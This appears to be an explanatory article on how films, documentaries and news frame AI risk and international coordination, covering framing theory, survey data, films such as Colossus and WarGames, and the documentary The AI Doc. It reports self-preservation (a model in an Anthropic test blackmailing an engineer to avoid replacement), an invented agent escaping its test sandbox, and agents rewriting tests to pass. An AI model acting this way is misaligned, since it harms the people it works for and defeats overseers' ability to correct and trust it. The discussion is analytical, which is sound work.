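# How films and other popular media portray AI risk and international coordination

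## What does it mean for a film or news story to frame AI risk?

Popular portrayals of AI risk are the films, documentaries, books, online videos and news reports that tell a general audience what could go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). Such stories are older than the technology. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills astronauts. More recently, documentary makers, authors and campaigners have presented the danger as real, and many of them want governments to respond. They often call for countries to coordinate, with each limiting what it does with AI if the others do the same. A prominent example is the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*.

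Two films or news stories about AI risk can agree on every fact and still give their audiences very different ideas of what the danger is and who should deal with it. Media researchers call what differs between them a frame.

### Entman's definition

The definition of framing that researchers still use most widely comes from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame a subject is to select some parts of it and make them salient, which means easier for an audience to notice, understand or remember. The selection favours one reading of the situation. That reading can define a problem by setting out what someone or something is doing and what harm this causes, diagnose the cause, pass moral judgement on whoever or whatever is responsible, and recommend a remedy and predict its effects.

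Entman's example was American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters picked out certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems. They named communist rebels as the source, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side. But Entman allowed that a text may define a problem without offering a remedy, as many films about AI do.

Wording alone can change people's choices. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same options in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would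 die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22% chose the certain option.

That result is striking, but the subjects had only one paragraph of information and no prior opinions about the imaginary disease. People who watch a film about AI have usually heard something about it already.

Frames also work by leaving things out. Entman argues that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. Reporters hardly mentioned negotiation because the political elites they followed had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. Without publicity, the idea won few supporters, so politicians faced no pressure to take it up. Films about AI can leave out options in the same way. If a director interviews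 one engineer who wants to build carefully and another who wants to build fast, the film shows a disagreement, but a viewer could leave without learning that anyone had proposed a treaty.

### One event in two summaries

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself instead of only answering questions. The agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's computers. This event and both of these summaries of it are invented.

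> An AI agent escaped from its test environment on Tuesday and broke into the computers of a freight company, where it copied files for six hours before engineers shut it down. Nobody had told the agent to look for a way out. It found a network connection that staff at the AI company had left open. "We are building things we don't know how to control," said a computer scientist, who wants governments to agree on limits on the most powerful systems.

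> Staff at an AI company left a network connection open during a test on Tuesday, exposing a freight company's files for six hours. An AI agent went through the connection without being told to and copied files until engineers shut it down. "A bank that ran its systems like this would be paying a fine," said a security auditor, who wants regular inspections and wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause.

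Both versions have the open connection, the missing instruction, the six hours and the shutdown. Entman's four functions come out differently all the same:

| | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI system acts outside human control | A company runs a risky test carelessly |
| Cause | Developers build systems they do not understand | Staff left a connection open |
| Moral judgement | Building such systems is reckless | The company was negligent |
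| Remedy | Governments agree on limits | Inspections, fines and compensation |

Much of the framing comes from the subject of the opening sentence, which is the agent that "escaped" in the first summary and the staff who "left a network connection open" in the second. Most of the rest comes from the choice of expert, since a computer scientist and a security auditor will each tend to propose remedies from their own field.

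Neither summary is false, and readers cannot tell from the shared facts which is the better guide. That depends on whether the next agent would find another way out once the company had closed this one, which neither reporter knows. If it would, inspecting network connections will not help for long; otherwise, a treaty is a much larger response than such a small mistake calls for.

### The ideas and people behind the dispute

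The first summary will seem overdramatic to a reader who does not know the ideas behind it. One is superintelligence, which means AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. People disagree about whether anyone will build it, and how soon. Another idea is extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans.

The argument that AI poses an extinction risk starts with a worry about goals. Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into it directly. They train the system by repeatedly adjusting it so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. The resulting system does whatever scored well, which may differ from what the developers intended. If they reward an agent for making a program pass its tests, for example, the agent may learn to rewrite the tests. This is a nuisance in a small program, but the consequences could be much worse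 with a superintelligent system. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, the argument goes, and harder to reach after being switched off, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goal might resist correction and might succeed. This would not require malice or consciousness. Critics can accept the point about tests and still doubt the rest, because the later steps concern systems that nobody has been able to study.

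Three groups of speakers appear repeatedly in films and news reports about AI risk. Extinction-risk advocates argue that advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity, and that this risk should drive policy. Technology optimists argue that the benefits of fast development, in medicine for instance, outweigh its dangers, so delay also harms people. Present-harm critics prioritize harms that are already occurring, such as biased decisions, lost work, surveillance and data centres' energy use. Many of them regard talk of superintelligence as hype that makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

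The first summary of the break-in would probably sound familiar to an extinction-risk advocate, and the second to a present-harm critic. A technology optimist might want a third, in which the test revealed a fault that engineers can now repair. These labels fit arguments better than people, because an executive can warn of extinction and defend building quickly in the same interview.

### What each kind of work is evidence of

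A feature film is poor evidence of how AI fails, because its writers need a villain and an ending and choose the machine's behaviour to suit. It is better evidence of what film-makers at the time expected audiences to find believable or frightening. A documentary can establish that a particular person made a claim on camera, but not that the claim is true, and its director decides who speaks, for how long and who gets the last word.

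A campaign film is made or paid for by an organisation to win support for a demand. Its makers have no duty to be balanced, but it is a very good source for what the organisation wants. Some documentaries come close to this, so it helps to check who paid for them and whether they end by asking viewers to act.

Popular books give an author room to set out an argument step by step, so they are the best place to look for the step that fails. Online videos and podcasts vary more than any other kind of media, from ten-minute animations to interviews that run for hours. Their public view counts are weak evidence of influence because they measure how often people started a video, not whether they finished it or believed it.

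A single news report, if the journalist has checked it, is evidence that an event took place, while several hundred together can show which speakers and remedies editors take seriously. Researchers study this through content analysis, in which they count themes, speakers or claims in a defined set of works by fixed rules. Entman complained that they often add up positive and negative statements as though each had equal weight, when a headline plainly has more weight than a remark in the last paragraph. He also argued that a reporter can follow the rules of objectivity and scatter some opposing facts through a story, yet leave its dominant frame untouched.

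The works that get discussed are also an uneven sample of the world's, which is a real gap for a subject that involves agreement between countries. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a joint project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, covers both fictional and factual narratives, but it is limited to the English-speaking West and focuses mainly on the United Kingdom.

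### How many people meet AI on a screen

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, conducted in July 2019 by researchers at Google and Ipsos. In it, 45% said they had learned about AI from social media, 42% from television reports and commentary, and 40% from films or television shows. Only 13% mentioned their own experience with products that use AI. One American respondent asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". The averages are rough because the online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria lean towards city dwellers. The paper also cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which 19% had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

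American figures from spring 2020 are close to these. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people about their sources of information about AI, allowing more than one answer. Entertainment was named by 560 people (46%) and news by 572 (47%).

Both surveys predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their findings are probably somewhat dated. Newer research on where people learn about AI tends to cover narrow groups. In *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), a survey of 205 pupils, 74% looked to social media for information about AI and 36% to teachers. *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* (2026) covers 221 nurses. Depending on the application, 31% to 39% of them had learned about everyday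 AI from media, television or radio, and 34% to 50% from social media. Neither result separates films from other media.

The best recent evidence on the American public as a whole concerns what people first associate with AI, which need not be where they learned about it. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults on the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001*. In the 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues, 37% of respondents answered with robots or androids when asked to describe AI in one word, but the two questions differ too much for the gap to count as a measured decline. Still, people now have their own experience of AI to compare with the films. In the February 2026 survey, 36%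 said they interact with AI at least several times a day. Some also get news from chatbots (13%, according to Pew Research Center, 2026).

### Why content does not show effect

The popularity of frightening films about AI is only weak evidence that they make people afraid of AI. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because salience depends partly on what people already believe. Viewers may overlook a point the director emphasizes if it doesn't connect with their existing beliefs, and may remember a passing remark because it does. Research on other sciences also supports this caution. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* reviews studies in which audiences drew on fiction selectively and critically, knowing it was fiction.

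In their survey, Nader and colleagues found no significant relationship between getting information from entertainment and expecting an AI takeover. Such a relationship should appear if takeover films teach people to expect a takeover. The belief was somewhat more common among people who thought the portrayals realistic. About 24% of them believed that AI could take over the world, against 19% of those who did not find the portrayals realistic. People who thought the portrayals realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scary films simply make people afraid of AI.

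A University of Delaware survey of 1,900 American adults in March 2020 fits that account even less well. Among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67% thought that more should be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who never watch it. People who already like technology may watch more science fiction, so this does not show that watching it makes people keen on AI. Separating the two explanations requires an exposure study, which compares people's views with and without seeing a work, or before and after. In a thesis at the same university, Obozintsev ran a similar test using short framed messages about AI. Presenting the technology positively while also addressing popular fears produced stronger positive emotions, but the frames had no other discernible effect on what people thought of it.

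## What do fiction films show going wrong with AI, and what stops it?

In most well-known films about dangerous AI, people hand a machine control of something important, usually weapons, and then cannot take it back. One person or a small team normally stops the machine. Governments appear in nearly all of these stories, but mostly because they built the machine or want to own it.

The table compares nine stories and reveals how each one ends. Every story is famous or gives governments a large role, so the proportions in the table are no guide to AI fiction in general. The two *Mission: Impossible* films about an AI called the Entity count as one story.

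| Story | What goes wrong | Why | How it ends | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dune* (novel 1965, films 2021 and 2024) | In the distant past, people who owned thinking machines enslaved others | People let machines think for them | A holy war destroys the machines and a ban follows | Prohibition |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | American and Soviet defence computers take over the world | Each government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons | The computers win | Joint government action, which fails |
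| *WarGames* (1983) | A defence computer nearly starts a nuclear war | The military take people out of the launch decision, and the computer cannot tell a game from a war | The computer works out that nobody can win | The machine learns better |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Skynet, a defence computer, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors | The military trust Skynet with everything | The heroine crushes one robot, but the war is still coming | A hero destroys a machine |
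| *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) | The same war threatens | A company copies a chip from the first robot | The heroes blow up the laboratory and melt the chips | Sabotage |
| *The Creator* (2023) | A nuclear explosion hits Los Angeles, and America goes to war against AI | America blames AI, while an AI soldier blames human error | The heroes destroy the space station that America uses to hunt AIs | Prohibition, which turns into a war |
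| *The Wandering Earth II* (2023) | The Moon falls towards the Earth | An AI secretly caused the accident | Countries break up the Moon together, but nobody stops the AI | Joint government action |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | The Entity seizes nuclear arsenals | A cyberweapon escapes control, and every major power wants to own it | Ethan Hunt's team traps it in a storage device | A hero captures the machine |
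| *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) | A military robot turns on its makers | A campaigner against AI secretly set it loose | Another robot destroys it | A hero destroys the machine, and its inventor calls for regulation |

In none of these stories does an agreement between countries stop a dangerous machine. *Dune* comes closest, but there the ban follows a war.

### Heroes, saboteurs and a machine that learns

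*The Terminator* barely explains why Skynet attacks. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, sums up Skynet as a system that gains self-awareness and perceives humans as a threat, and the film adds little more. The remedy does not address the cause. Sarah Connor destroys the robot that Skynet sent back in time to kill her, then drives off to prepare for a war she cannot prevent.

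In the sequel, Skynet's operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing American missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in America. It barely needs weapons of its own because each country has promised to destroy the other if attacked.

The heroes target the research rather than that standoff. They persuade Miles Dyson, the engineer who would have built Skynet, to help them blow up his own laboratory. This works because one company holds the only chip and one man understands it. Sabotage would achieve much less if several rival laboratories already knew how to build the technology, because the others would carry on. The next film in the series, *Terminator 3* (2003), reveals that the explosion only postponed the war.

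*WarGames* departs from the usual remedies by having the computer learn that nuclear war cannot be won. After many American missile crews refuse to launch during a drill, officials give the launch decision to a computer. A teenager breaks into it by telephone, thinking that he has found a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up and begins searching for the real launch codes. Officers cannot switch it off, because the computers in the missile silos would interpret the shutdown as the destruction of the command centre by an enemy, and would launch. The boy and the computer's designer make it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war it can think of and stops trying to launch the missiles.

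That ending is charming, but it is a poor plan because it depends on the machine drawing the right conclusion in time. At the start of the film, a general argues for a more useful remedy, which is to leave people in charge of the missiles. Nobody in the film proposes talking to the Soviet Union.

### Bans and regulation

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* takes place thousands of years after a revolt known as the Butlerian Jihad, whose chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert's account of the danger is unusual for science fiction because the villains were the people who owned the machines. Other people had handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, and this allowed the owners to enslave them.

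Herbert also worked out what problems a ban would cause. People trained from childhood do the calculating, and starship navigators depend on a drug that comes from a single planet, so the great families fight over that planet. The novel has no inspectors, and the ban holds because nearly everyone regards it as a religious duty. In the later books, the planet Ix profits from selling devices that come close to breaking the rule. Denis Villeneuve's two films leave out almost all of this, so a viewer who has not read the book could easily miss that there is a ban.

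In *The Creator*, only half the world accepts a ban on AI. After the explosion in Los Angeles, America and its allies outlaw AI, but a bloc called New Asia goes on building robots and living alongside them. America cannot persuade New Asia to stop, so it sends soldiers and an armed space station to destroy the robots there. The film is on the robots' side. Its most sympathetic character is a robot child, and one of the AI soldiers says that a human coding error caused the explosion and that officials blamed the machines.

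If he is right, the ban rests on a false accusation and the war is a crime. Otherwise, America has a real problem, because a ban at home offers little protection from a dangerous system built abroad. The film settles this by making the robots kind. Nobody tries to negotiate a deal that would let New Asia keep some kinds of AI if it gave up others and accepted inspections. The film also reuses an old contrast between East and West. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories, such as the Terminator, with Japanese characters like Doraemon, a friendly robot cat.

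*M3GAN 2.0* is the only story in the table where someone campaigns for regulation. Gemma, who invented the killer doll of the first film, now argues for controls on AI. Her ally turns out to have set a military robot loose to frighten governments into restricting the technology. At the end, Gemma still wants rules, but ones that let people and AI live together. In both recent Hollywood films whose plots involve restricting AI, the people who want the toughest restrictions are the villains, though two films are too few to call a trend.

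An older reason why rules do badly in fiction is that the plot depends on their failure. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, are the genre's most famous rules, and his stories are about how they go wrong. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the literary scholar Kanta Dihal calls the laws a storytelling device and points out that there would be no story if they worked perfectly. She found it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report had referred to them.

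### When governments work together

*Colossus* treats international cooperation more carefully than any of the other films, and more gloomily. The American president announces that a computer designed by Charles Forbin will run the country's nuclear defences from inside a mountain, where nobody can interfere with it. Almost at once, Colossus reports that there is another system, Guardian, which the Soviet Union has built. Colossus asks for a link to it, and both governments allow this, partly to learn what the other side's machine can do. The computers start with simple multiplication, pass the limits of human mathematics, and settle on a language that nobody else can read.

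The two leaders then do roughly what a supporter of coordination would want, talking directly and agreeing to cut the link together. Each computer responds by launching a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link, but too late to save a Soviet oil complex. They keep cooperating in secret. Technicians start replacing parts of the warheads with dummies under cover of routine maintenance, until Colossus explodes two missiles in their silos as punishment. Colossus promises the world peace on its own terms. The film ends with Forbin answering "Never" when it tells him that people will come to love it.

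The two governments fail because they cooperate too late. Once they are frightened, they trust each other well enough, but by then they have given away the power to enforce any agreement. An earlier agreement would have faced a different problem, verification, which means checking that the parties keep an agreement without relying on their word. The Americans learn about Guardian only because Colossus detects it, and no treaty can limit a programme that one side does not know exists. The computers avoid this problem by sharing everything over an open line, which their owners would never have done.

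The governments in the two *Mission: Impossible* films do not cooperate. Whoever controls the Entity could control the world's information, so every major power is after the key to it. Hunt won't give the key to any of them, including his own government. In the second film the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another, and American advisers urge the president to strike the other nuclear powers before it takes over American weapons too. This contest to capture an existing AI differs a little from the usual idea of an AI race, in which companies or countries develop AI faster than they think safe because they expect rivals to do so. The fear is much the same, though, because each government thinks the Entity would be safest in its own hands.

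The president refuses to strike and gives Hunt the help he asks for. Hunt succeeds by a fraction of a second and leaves with the Entity in his possession. Audiences can accept this as a happy ending because they have watched him turn down power for eight films. The ending is no use as a model for policy, which has to work when someone else holds the device.

Of these films, *The Wandering Earth II*, a Chinese film directed by Frant Gwo, shows cooperation working best. The Sun is about to destroy the Earth, so a world government builds thousands of giant engines to push the planet out of the solar system. When the Moon begins to fall, countries pool their nuclear weapons to break it apart, and older astronauts from many nations volunteer to stay behind and set them off. Diplomats argue at length about whether any of this is possible. The hero of the political plot is a Chinese representative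 whose main achievement is keeping the others from giving up.

The part about AI is much darker. The world government has banned research into "digital life", which would let people live on as computer copies of themselves. An engineer breaks the ban by loading a copy of his dead daughter into one of the government's most advanced computers. In a scene during the closing credits, that line of computers turns out to have become an AI called MOSS. MOSS says that it caused the disasters, including the fall of the Moon, and that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. The government is the most capable in any of these films, and it coordinates a successful response to the falling Moon, a danger everyone can see. But it doesn't notice the AI that caused the fall, and a single grieving father gets round its sensible-looking ban.

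### What the surveys of AI fiction found

Nine stories chosen for their plots cannot show what AI fiction is usually like. The broadest survey is by Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, who looked at 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs. Each pair joins a hope to the fear that shadows it:

- People hope for much longer lives (immortality) and fear losing their identity (inhumanity). The digital copies in *The Wandering Earth II* belong here.
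- People hope for a life free of work (ease) and fear becoming redundant (obsolescence). This is close to how the trouble in *Dune* began.
- People hope that AI will fulfil their desires (gratification) and fear that humans will no longer need each other (alienation). In the first *M3GAN* (2022), an orphaned girl grows attached to a robot doll.
- People hope that AI will give them power over others (dominance) and fear that it will turn against them (uprising). *Colossus*, the *Terminator* films and the Entity films all belong here.

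Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. The last pair matters most for international politics because the hope is a cause of the danger. A government that wants power over its rivals has a reason to build the machine it should fear. Cave and Dihal's categories cover what people want from AI and what they fear, but not who restores control or how.

The Royal Society's report describes a much larger analysis, of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which also identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring motif in films about AI. Most of the report draws instead on four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018 with more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians, and it is not presented as a systematic review. The participants thought that Western portrayals swing between exaggerated hope and melodramatic fear, and that the machines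 too often look like people.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from several disciplines in the summer of 2020 about what stories about AI leave out. The interviewees thought the dominant stories were either too rosy, with AI solving all the world's problems, or too frightening, with AI taking over the world or people's jobs. The film they mentioned most was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They thought there was a lack of stories about AI in ordinary use, in factories, on farms and in sorting the post. "A lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories", one of them said. The paper suggests that these stories go untold because sensational ones attract more attention and advertising money.

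This argument has weaknesses. Chubb and colleagues say that they studied experts' beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. People recalling AI films also tend to name the famous ones, which may be the most dramatic. The experts interviewed agreed that talk of superintelligence distracts from more pressing issues, but nobody measured whether it does. Some of the interviewees' claims have also dated badly. In 2020, before ChatGPT, one called it "absolute nonsense" that AI could substitute for humans, arguing that no system had wide scope or flexibility.

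When Chubb and her co-authors asked scholars what AI stories lack, the scholars seem to have largely overlooked international agreement, as film-makers have. Chubb and her co-authors grouped the scholars' suggestions under nine themes, from health and the environment to spirituality. The economics and policy theme includes universal basic income, public services and the National Health Service, but no treaties.

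In *Untold AI video*, Chris Noessel describes a 2018 study in which he compared the lessons a viewer might take from films and television series about AI with the recommendations in published manifestos on the subject. No film or series conveyed 29 of the recommendations. A fair number of films did match a category he added late, for the idea that AI will enable or require new models of governance.

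Noessel also ranked the works. He gave each one a point for a lesson that matched a recommendation, took away five for spreading a myth, and multiplied the result by the work's score from critics. *Colossus* came third and *The Terminator* eighth. The method involves a lot of personal judgement, he published the study himself, and he helped to write one of the manifestos. Still, other people can look at his categories and disagree with them.

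More recent work does not fill the gap. *The Nexus of Science Fiction, Box Office Success and Technology Representation* (2026), a content analysis of the Marvel superhero films, counted 23 appearances of technology as a theme, 15 of AI and 8 of robotics. Those totals do not separate Jarvis, a helpful assistant, from Ultron, who tries to wipe out humanity. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses a long list of films, series and books in which an AI behaves well or badly. The list came from prompting a language model to list titles, then repeatedly prompting it for ones it had missed. This method collects well-known works quickly but gives a poor sample, because a model is most likely to omit obscure stories.

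### Does drama need heroes and villains?

A common explanation for all this is that institutions are dull. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops similarly concluded that storytelling favours conflict and that a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a boring film. They added that film and television need bodies on screen and tend to favour human actors in human dramas. An individual character such as Sarah Connor is easier to film in this way than a committee.

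This explains why AI films are full of disasters. It doesn't explain as well why they have so few negotiations, because a negotiation is also a conflict. *Thirteen Days* (2000) made a thriller out of American officials arguing about Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Contagion* (2011) follows public health officials through a pandemic that no hero defeats alone. *Colossus*, an AI film, consists largely of gripping meetings between worried men.

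AI fiction also has counterexamples. In *Psycho-Pass: The Movie* (2015), a Japanese animated film that Noessel ranked fifth, a corrupt government has reprogrammed a crime-fighting AI to overlook its own members. A police officer uncovers this and convinces the country's android leader to resign to allow free elections. *The Wandering Earth II*, which runs nearly three hours and includes a great deal of diplomacy, took about $615 million at the box office, slightly more than either of the films about the Entity. One of its producers was the state-owned China Film Group, and a state may have its own reasons to like films in which governments save the world. The film's success shows that a large audience will watch such a story, but not that a Hollywood studio would pay for one.

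Money is probably a better explanation than drama. The Royal Society's report quotes the director Lana Wachowski complaining that studios approve films on the basis of past films. The table supports her complaint, since *The Creator* is the only work in it since 2021 that is not a sequel, a prequel or a new version of an old book. If the films that made money had a hero who destroys the machine, the next ones will too. The report adds that one successful film that breaks the pattern can give studios a new model to copy.

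Prevention is difficult for screenwriters to dramatise, as Dihal's remark about Asimov suggests. If a treaty works, nobody builds the machine and the audience has nothing to fear. The same problem arises when a hero prevents the disaster, but *Terminator 2* solves it with time travel. Viewers see the nuclear war before Sarah Connor tries to stop it, so they know what is at stake. *WarGames* achieves this by showing the war as a simulation on the command centre's screens. A film about an AI treaty could use either method.

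## What does the 2026 documentary The AI Doc argue?

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, who directed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, argue that AI could cure diseases or wipe out humanity. They say the AI race makes disaster more likely, but they think public pressure can still change where it leads. The film follows Roher, an expectant father, as he asks people in the field what sort of world his child will grow up in. It ends by calling for governments to negotiate, which AI fiction rarely does.

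The word "apocaloptimist" in the film's title comes from Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to eDiscovery Today's *The AI Doc* (2026), a viewer's account on a legal technology blog, Matheny coins it late in the film to describe someone who takes both the catastrophe and the promise seriously. In a feature carried by SHOOTonline, Roher said that he is not an optimist and does not expect an apocalypse: "I believe it is both at the same time".

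### The case for extinction risk

The film-makers asked every interviewee what AI is, and an early montage shows experts trying to answer. The experts then describe how a chatbot learns, a part of the film that the cartoonist Chatfield (2026) recounts in *Apocaloptimism & Why We Should Probably Stop Letting Billionaires Grade Their Own Homework* after a New York screening. Developers feed the system a vast amount of human writing and give it one job, predicting the next word. To improve, it has to learn the patterns behind the words, and so it learns arithmetic and even research-level chemistry that nobody programmed into it.

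Some of the experts say that AI systems are grown rather than programmed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, explains the phrase in a guide for viewers, MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026). When ordinary software has a fault, an engineer can look for the line of code that causes it. A trained AI system instead consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and its engineers cannot tell what it has learned by reading them.

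That is a fair description of how AI differs from other software, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. Farmers grew crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes. The case that AI is dangerous depends on two further arguments.

One of the film's arguments is that power is useful for almost any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, explains this in the film, and the AI blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, sums it up as "you cannot fetch the coffee if you're dead". The film illustrates the point with a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave an AI access to a simulated company's emails, which revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the AI used the affair to blackmail him.

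Chatfield stresses that nobody taught the system to do this. The test is therefore good evidence that such behaviour is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how often an AI would do this in a real office, because the researchers invented the affair and left it where the system would read about it. In a report from the premiere, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, Silverstein (2026) writes that the AI acted because it "feared" being replaced. The test does not show this, since a system could use blackmail without feeling fear if being replaced would stop it from reaching its goal.

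The other argument is that smarter beings may not care about us. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, says that people don't hate ants but will still build a motorway over an anthill. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI says nobody should like their chances on a planet shared with much smarter beings that want different things.

The ant analogy is memorable because it doesn't need a malicious machine, which was the weakest part of *The Terminator*. But ants did not build people and had no chance to shape human goals, whereas AI developers at least try to shape their systems' goals. Whether they can do so reliably is the central technical question, usually called the alignment problem, and thezvi could not remember hearing the word "alignment" in the film.

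A viewer who saw only the film could reasonably wonder why nobody simply trains AI to be kind. MIRI's guide explains the difficulty with an example. If you train an AI to paint your house red and it does, it may care about red houses, or about your approval, or it may just like bright colours. You cannot tell which from watching it paint, and each motive would lead it to act differently in a new situation.

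The film also includes predictions about timing. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, suggests that AI could become superhuman this decade. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the effects of technology, says he knows people working on AI risk who do not expect their child to reach high school. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026) quotes that remark, but other accounts go further than the quote. In Nonfics' *'The AI Doc' Review*, an interviewee predicts outright that today's babies won't make it to high school, and Chatfield describes the worried parents as researchers who are building the technology themselves.

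### Looking for hope

Roher tells all this to his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, who is now pregnant. She tells him to find some hope. He openly asks whether there is a way to become an optimist, so the next part of the film is a search for reassurance as much as for the truth. thezvi admired this honesty.

The film also interviews technology optimists. Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors, says that children born today are entering a "glorious transformation". Others expect AI to cure diseases, manage the climate and give every child a tutor. Some think slowing AI development would be unethical, because people would die of things that AI could have prevented. One interviewee says the real question is whether humanity can survive without human-level AI, and gives an asteroid strike as an example of a threat.

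Roher asks people on both sides whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky says he won't, as things stand. Most of the optimists think there has never been a better time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advises people to do whatever they would have done anyway.

thezvi complains that the optimists hardly argue at all. They say that technology has been good for people in the past and that people always fear new inventions. Both are true, and both are some evidence that this fear is exaggerated too. Neither is an answer to Ladish or Leahy, because a steam engine had no goals that could conflict with its owner's. Better arguments exist. An optimist could say that companies will find and fix bad behaviour while AI systems are still weak, or that people will use some AIs to watch others. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar complaint, that there are better reasons to think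 extinction unlikely than the ones in the film.

The producers may have cut the optimists' best material, or the optimists may never have offered any good material. thezvi believes the second explanation, and the producer Jonathan Wang has said that his colleague Ted Tremper asked interviewees to convince him of their view so that the film could represent it properly. This does not show which explanation is right, because the filmmakers had over 3,300 pages of transcripts and made a film of under two hours. However, Guillaume Verdon, the best-known campaigner for faster AI development, who posts online as Beff Jezos, called the film pretty balanced.

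### Present harms and the race

The film then turns to critics who focus on AI's present harms. Karen Hao, a journalist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, describe data centres that use huge amounts of electricity and water, some in dry parts of the United States. Bender also objects that the debate so far leaves out people whom AI already affects. Other interviewees discuss job losses and deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos or images. One notes that AI workers need no sleep and won't join a union.

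Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, thinks the film should have spent much more time on fake nude images and chatbots that had helped people to kill themselves. His main criticism is that Roher lets the optimists promise tutors and doctors for everyone without asking who will pay for them. A UPI review carried by Reality TV World similarly points out that nobody in the film mentions insurance, though better medical AI is of little use to an American whose insurance doesn't cover it.

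The order of the interviews also makes a data centre's water use seem minor, because the critics who focus on present harms appear after the audience has heard that everyone may die. If Bender had spoken first, the audience might have judged the later interviews in light of her point that predictions of extinction distract from real victims.

Roher then realises that he can't have AI's benefits without its dangers. An AI that understands biology well enough to cure cancer could also help someone design a lethal virus. A patient AI tutor could also spy on the child it teaches and manipulate her for a company's profit. In a podcast about the film, Harris said that cancer drugs do nothing to prevent biological weapons, but biological weapons could destroy the society that would have benefited from the drugs.

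From this point, the film mostly blames competition, both between companies and between the United States and China. Chatfield credits Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, with the clearest statement of the problem, which is that whoever sacrifices the most safety will get there first. Another interviewee claims there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on building an AI that might end the world. The comparison is slightly unfair, because food inspectors know what to look for, while no one can yet say with the same confidence what to look for in a frontier AI system.

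In Entman's framing terms, the film changes its diagnosis halfway through. In the early interviews, the cause of the problem is the nature of the machines, which nobody understands and which may not care about us. Later, the cause is the incentives of the people building them. The two causes need different remedies, because an agreement that ended the race would leave the machines as hard to understand as before and would mainly give people time to study them.

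### Three chief executives

Roher decides that the people building AI should have answers, so he interviews Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta do not appear. Accounts differ on whether they refused, failed to reply or were too busy.

When Roher asks Altman to promise that everything will be fine, Altman replies that this is impossible. Altman is not worried about having a child himself, though it unsettles him a little that children will never be smarter than AI. When Roher asks what the companies will do about safety, Altman says they will test each new model carefully, release it gradually, see whether it is safe and then take the next step. He admits that this is less flashy than a scientist solving the whole problem with one idea.

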